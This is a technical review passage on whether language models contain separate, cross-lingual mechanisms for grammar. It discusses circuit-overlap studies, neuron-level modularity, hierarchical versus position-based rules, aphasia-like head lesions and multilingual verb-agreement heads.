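Kumon and Yanaka tested this most thoroughly. Their fillers include *who*, *the man* and *the kid*, so a head that recognises only question words would not stand out in every construction. They found the same pattern when they repeated the swaps with new templates and an entirely separate vocabulary. Distance alone does not explain the result, because different heads were important in controls such as "Paris is the capital of", where the model has to connect words about as far apart as a filler and its gap. The same three heads also stood out in 20 embedded questions from real web text.

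Agreement needs the same kind of test. Researchers could take the layer 13 head that carries the subject's number in Pythia-1b and swap its output in phrases where an adjective separates the determiner from the noun, using words that appear in none of the subject-verb prompts. If the model then switched its preference from *chair* to *chairs*, the two kinds of agreement would share a head that moves number information, as well as units that respond to errors.

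## Whether grammar is separate from other abilities and shared across languages

Heads shared by several constructions form a grammar module only if other abilities don't depend on them. The three filler-gap heads in Pythia-1b also helped with islands, binding and polarity, but no result so far rules out that they help with factual recall or arithmetic too. Showing that grammar is separate requires comparing grammatical tasks with other kinds of tasks.

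### Formal and functional tasks

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared five formal tasks, which test whether a model gets the form of language right, and five functional tasks, which test what it can do with language. They took this distinction from neuroscience, where some researchers argue that the brain has a language network that responds to well-formed language but not to mathematics or music.

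The formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, the gender of pronouns ("Maria said that she"), negative polarity, category names ("Roses are a type of flower"), and the plurals of made-up words (one *trult*, two *trults*). The functional tasks were completing the sentence about Mary and John with the right name, tracking which object is in which box, recalling an object's colour, choosing a year later than a given one, and naming capital cities.

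Hanna and colleagues looked for each task's circuit, a set of connections between heads and MLP blocks, in each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They estimated each connection's effect from gradients at several points, rather than one, between the model's activations on a normal text and its activations on an altered one. They then kept the connections with the largest effects, helpful or harmful, until the model recovered at least 85% of its performance while all other connections carried values from the altered text. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections, and the circuit for colours contained 3.00%.

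The table gives the median overlap between circuits (the Jaccard index) and the median cross-task faithfulness, which is how well one task's circuit performs another task.

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

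The overlaps between circuits do not point to a single grammar network. Nearly all of them exceed chance, but two formal circuits share only slightly more connections than a formal and a functional one. By comparison, the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task, overlapped by 0.43. Hanna and colleagues also clustered the tasks by overlap. Agreement, polarity and made-up plurals formed a group, but the next task to join it was a non-grammatical one, choosing a later year.

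When measured by cross-task faithfulness, however, circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Clustering by this measure put all five formal tasks in a group of their own.

Both results can hold because overlap counts every shared connection equally, however much it matters to the task. Suppose each circuit has 100 connections and any two circuits share 20, which gives an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. If two agreement tasks share the connections that carry information about the plural, one circuit will partly work for the other task. If agreement and geography share 20 connections that matter little to either, neither circuit will work for the other task, even though the overlap is the same. The low overlap is therefore evidence against the claim that grammatical tasks share one set of components. The transfer results support the weaker claim that grammatical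 tasks share more of their important components with each other than with functional tasks.

The transfer is still weak in absolute terms. A faithfulness of 0 means the model behaves as it does on the altered text, which for agreement means preferring the wrong verb. If the margin is 1 for the full model and −1 on the altered text, a faithfulness of 0.11 corresponds to a margin of −0.78. A typical formal circuit therefore leaves the model far from solving another formal task.

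Hanna and colleagues also repeated the analysis using whole heads and MLP blocks as the units, a method closer to a head mask. The circuits for agreement and polarity then worked relatively well on each other's tasks and on those for made-up plurals and pronoun gender. But these circuits included around a quarter of the model, and larger circuits tend to transfer better.

Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit for a functional task in English generally does not contain the circuits for grammar, even though the task requires the model to read English. They also tested two tasks that don't involve sentences, arithmetic written in symbols and repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average. The connections shared by all circuits are mainly between MLP blocks, and every circuit included every MLP block. Excluding these shared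 connections lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

### Specialised neurons inside shared MLP blocks

An MLP block that every task needs can still contain neurons that only some tasks need. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tested this with 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks involved language, 20 involved formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine involved physical reasoning and nine involved social reasoning. For each task, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed, at the last token of the prompt, to the right answer. They then selected the top 0.1% of neurons.

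They then replaced the values of one task's neurons while the model worked on another task. The replacement values came from an altered version of the second task with a different correct answer. The table gives the average overlap between tasks and the average loss of accuracy, excluding tests of a task's neurons on that same task.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Loss on the same domain (points) | Loss on other domains (points) |
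|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language was the most separate domain in both directions. Disrupting the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on the language tasks by only 0.4 points. When the researchers read the output of models with disrupted language neurons, they found errors in syntax and word forms but largely intact reasoning.

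Part of the damage comes from the replacement values, which push the model towards a wrong answer. In one model, using mean values instead reduced the loss on other language tasks from 19.6 points to 6.2. The loss on other domains was 0.6 points, so the damage was still greater on language tasks.

These results look much more favourable to separation than those of Hanna and colleagues, but the two studies selected very different amounts of each model. The top 0.1% of neurons are those with the largest effects, while a circuit that preserves 85% of performance also includes many components with small effects. When the researchers widened their selection to the top 5% of neurons, the overlap rose from 12.9% to 14.1% within domains and from 3.0% to 10.2% between them. A plausible reading is that each domain relies on a core of specialised components and on others that are less specialised.

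It is too early to treat the core for language as a grammar module. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, and three of those five are variants of determiner-noun agreement. The neurons these tasks share may handle grammatical number, or they may just raise the probability of plural word forms, as some output neurons in Pythia-1b do.

The other reason is a control with GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks. The three kinds of reasoning did not separate in GPT-2, which the researchers take as evidence that vocabulary alone does not produce the modules. But language still separated from everything else. That separation can't depend on the ability to reason, so it may partly reflect differences in wording, format or the kind of answer. The researchers report that overlap carries information beyond the similarity of the prompts' meanings.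 This rules out similar meanings as the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out answer format.

The study also provides no direct evidence about attention heads. The most relevant result on heads so far comes from the K-MSHC search on Gemma, in which the heads that nearly every run selected for determiner-noun agreement hardly overlapped with those for arithmetic.

### Real grammar and rules that count words

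Arithmetic differs from grammar in so many ways that some separation between them is unsurprising. A stricter comparison keeps the words and the task the same and changes only the kind of rule. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) adapted such a comparison from a brain-scanning experiment. Its hierarchical rules were those of ordinary declarative, subordinate and passive sentences. Its linear rules were based on word positions, and no human language is thought to have such rules. One English rule made *doesn't* the fifth word ("a woman reads a doesn't chapter"), and another reversed the word order.

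The experiment used 18 grammars, some natural and some artificial, with three hierarchical and three linear rules in each of English, Italian and Japanese. Six models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters received ten labelled sentences from one grammar and then classified a new sentence by answering yes or no. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, was right on 96% to 98% of the English hierarchical sentences but only 61% to 81% of the English linear ones.

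The researchers used gradients to rank the individual output dimensions, or units, of attention and MLP modules, and selected the top 1% for each grammar. In all three languages, pairs of hierarchical grammars shared significantly more of these units than pairs of one hierarchical and one linear grammar. The researchers combined the units for all hierarchical grammars into one set and those for all linear grammars into another. Since the linear set was about twice as large, they reduced it to match the number of units the hierarchical set had in each layer. They also added a random set of the same size as a control. To ablate a set, they replaced the value of each unit with its mean at that position in the prompt.

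Removing the hierarchical units damaged judgements of hierarchical sentences more than removing the linear units or random ones. On linear sentences, the damage from removing hierarchical units did not differ significantly from the damage from removing linear units in any of the three languages (p = 0.73 for English, 0.33 for Italian and 0.06 for Japanese). In English, removing the hierarchical units also hurt judgements of linear sentences significantly more than removing random units, so the models seem to use some of the same units for both kinds of sentence.

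This one-way result may be partly a floor effect. On reversed English sentences, the intact models were right only 55% to 69% of the time, and guessing gives 50%, so their accuracy could not fall much.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tested whether the hierarchical units respond to familiar language rather than to structure. They replaced the English vocabulary with invented words, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle". The hierarchical units found with real English overlapped strongly with those found with hierarchical nonsense sentences. Removing the hierarchical English units damaged judgements of these nonsense sentences more than removing the linear English units did. The hierarchical units therefore do not depend on known nouns and verbs.

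The researchers made every ungrammatical hierarchical sentence by swapping the last two words of a correct one, so all the English ones end in an article ("a woman reads chapter a", "a chapter is read by woman a"). The nonsense sentences keep the articles and have the same error. A model could therefore use a simpler shortcut and judge all of them by checking whether the last word is *a* or *the*, which is a rule about position. Units that detect a stray article at the end would overlap across all the hierarchical grammars and transfer to nonsense words. Testing other errors, such as a wrong verb form in mid-sentence, would show whether the units respond to hierarchical structure.

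### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Neurologists have long studied whether grammar is separate from other abilities by examining aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often drop function words and endings, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but use wrong words and say little of substance. This contrast suggests a test for language models. If grammar has its own attention heads, switching them off should produce errors like those of Broca's aphasia but not those of Wernicke's.

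*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for such lesions in 11 models, including GPT-2 XL and models from the Llama 2, Pythia and Qwen3.5 families. The models told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia doing the same two tasks. Its five classes are control speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, two milder aphasias merged into one class, and "model scrambles", which are loops, stray brackets and other failures that no patient would produce. It classified 83.3% of new transcripts correctly.

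Their search method, CLAMP, combines two greedy procedures:

1. Zero each head alone, and rank the heads by how probable the classifier then considers the target type of speech.
2. Switch off heads in that order until the target's probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Switch heads back on, singly or in batches, as long as the probability stays above 0.5.

The researchers compared it with eight other methods on seven models, two stories and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia), which makes 42 settings. The table shows five of the nine methods.

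| Method | Guided by | Successes out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search over heads | similarity to patients' transcripts | 2 |
| Learned head mask, rounded and pruned | probability of patients' transcripts | 10 |
| Repeated sampling of head sets | classifier | 23 |
| Greedy search over weights | classifier | 25 |
| CLAMP | classifier | 38 |

The methods in the first and last rows use the same kind of search but different scores, so CLAMP's lead over the transcript-guided methods comes mostly from the classifier. Since the classifier also decides what counts as a success, the comparison favours the methods it guides. However, human experts agreed with the classifier's labels on 90% of the lesioned models' answers. Across all 11 models, CLAMP succeeded in 54 of 66 settings, including 15 of 22 for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. In Llama-2-13B-chat, switching off 101 of the 1,600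 heads reduced the story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

The lesions do not separate grammar from meaning. In the 13 cases where CLAMP found both a Broca and a Wernicke lesion for the same model and story, the two typically shared 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, and the total number of shared heads was three times what chance predicts. The lesions overlap because the first step ranks heads in nearly the same order for both, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. If removing a head makes a story more Broca-like, it nearly always makes the story more Wernicke-like too.

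The type of damage also failed to generalise. When the researchers asked the lesioned models other questions, such as "Tell me about your first job", the models' language was usually impaired, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the type of aphasia that the lesion was meant to cause. The damage also extended well beyond grammar. The median number of correct answers on 15 short tests of comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4. On multiple-choice questions about world history and general facts, the log-probability of the right answer typically fell by 0.89, which reduces its probability to about 41% of its original value. Some of that loss may reflect trouble with answering in the expected format rather than lost knowledge.

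When the researchers restored a single head's normal output while the model read the prompt, the answer usually no longer counted as the target type. This was true of 83% of a lesion's heads in the median case. The result seems to suggest a compact mechanism, but the classifier labelled 80% of these answers as scrambles and only 13% as control speech. The third step of the search also normally continues until switching any one more head back on would bring the probability to 0.5 or below, so the lesions it returns depend on nearly all of their heads by design. Restoring all the heads while the model read the prompt did repair much of the damage, raising the median on the short tests from 4 to 8.

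The researchers also altered intact models by adding a direction to their residual stream. Each direction was the difference between the model's average state when reading patients' transcripts and its average state when reading control speakers' transcripts. The Broca and Wernicke directions were similar (median cosine of 0.79 to 0.90), but unlike the lesions, they still produced the intended type of speech on new prompts. At least one of two experts recognised the intended type in 44 of 76 Broca answers and 44 of 77 Wernicke answers, and the other type in only 9 and 13, respectively. The steered models may be imitating the style of the transcripts rather than losing an ability, but the difference between the two kinds of speech was still easier to isolate as a direction than as a set of heads.

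### Syntax and meaning in the same units

Directions can separate what units mix. Suppose a model has a syntactic quantity $s$ and a semantic quantity $m$, and stores them in two units as

$$h_1 = \frac{s+m}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{s-m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Deleting either unit damages both quantities. But $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt{2} = s$, so removing that one combination deletes the syntax and leaves the meaning intact.

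*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* generalises this idea. The method learns a matrix $Q$ that rewrites a network's state $h$ in three parts:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,]$$

For language models, $z_A$ is meant to hold syntax and $z_B$ meaning. The researchers trained $Q$ to bring sentences with the same grammatical template but different words close together in $z_A$, and paraphrases close together in $z_B$. They compared three kinds of matrix: one that only sorts the existing units into groups, one that can also rotate the space, and one that can be any invertible matrix within a limit on how far it distorts the space. The third kind separated syntax from meaning best.

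The clearest causal evidence comes from small recurrent networks that the researchers trained on simple decision tasks. They deleted the part of the state assigned to each task in turn and checked whether the network could still do the other. In networks with one type of activation function, assigning each unit to the task that made it vary more gave a separation score of 0.00, and a learned sorting of the units gave 0.08. A rotation raised the score to 0.37, and an invertible matrix raised it to 0.47. An analysis of single units would therefore have found almost no modularity in these networks.

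The methods describe a weaker test for the language models. The researchers checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in each part shared its template or were paraphrases of it. This shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately when it predicts a word. The researchers also averaged the vectors over all the words in a sentence, so the result does not show which heads wrote the information. $Q$ is also far more flexible than a head mask. For vectors of 768 numbers, the length in GPT-2 small, $Q$ has 589,824 entries, while a mask has 144 gates.

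Even if the separation is causal, head masks for syntax and meaning could overlap, because a head that writes both $s$ and $m$ has to stay on in both masks.

### Agreement heads in 29 languages

A mechanism for grammar could also be general in that it serves many languages. Gidi and colleagues looked for agreement heads in six models from five families, testing 29 languages. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the person or number of its subject in the tested cases. In four it never does, and in English only the third person singular has its own ending.

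The prompts, translated into each language, were conjugation exercises that began "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense" and continued with a pronoun and the start of the verb. The researchers ran the model on a prompt with one pronoun, inserted a single head's output from a run with another pronoun, and measured how far this restored the matching verb form. They repeated this for every head, then correlated the absolute values of the effects across heads for pairs of languages within the same model.

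Among languages that conjugate verbs, the correlations were strongly positive in every model family, even between distantly related languages. Languages without conjugation had clearly less similar lists of heads. The heads for English resembled those of conjugating languages more in the third person singular, where the verb needs an ending, than in cases where it does not. This suggests that the shared heads respond to the need for agreement and not merely to a change of pronoun.

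Gidi and colleagues then took the heads that ranked in the top 20 for both languages in a pair and measured how much of their attention went to the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt. Many of these heads divided their attention similarly in both languages, so they probably serve a similar function in each.

Some of this similarity may come from the task. All the prompts have the same structure, and a head that copies the stem from the infinitive would be useful in any language that conjugates verbs. Scoring the contrast between two verb forms removes much of this effect, because both forms have the same stem, and the languages were most alike on this score. But languages that don't conjugate have no second form to contrast, so the comparison with them relies on the less specific score. Ignoring the sign of a head's effect also makes two languages look alike when the head promotes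 the right form in one and suppresses it in the other. Finally, the results may not extend to sentences that separate subject and verb, since the pronoun comes right before the verb in these prompts.

Other evidence points to partial sharing. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that grammatically similar languages share more of the units that respond to agreement errors. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that even for the artificial rule of reversing word order, the units used in English, Italian and Japanese were more similar than those used for arbitrary pairs of linear rules.

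Masks for whole languages suggest that the model specialises only slightly by language. In a 2023 study, Choenni and colleagues found a mask for German. When the model classified German reviews, this mask raised the share of German texts among the most influential training examples by only 2 percentage points, and 65% of those examples were still in other languages. These masks preserve everything the model needs to classify a review or recognise a paraphrase, including vocabulary and topic, so they can't show whether the German-specific part involves grammar. Training masks on the same grammatical contrast in several languages, then testing each mask on the other languages, would answer that more directly.
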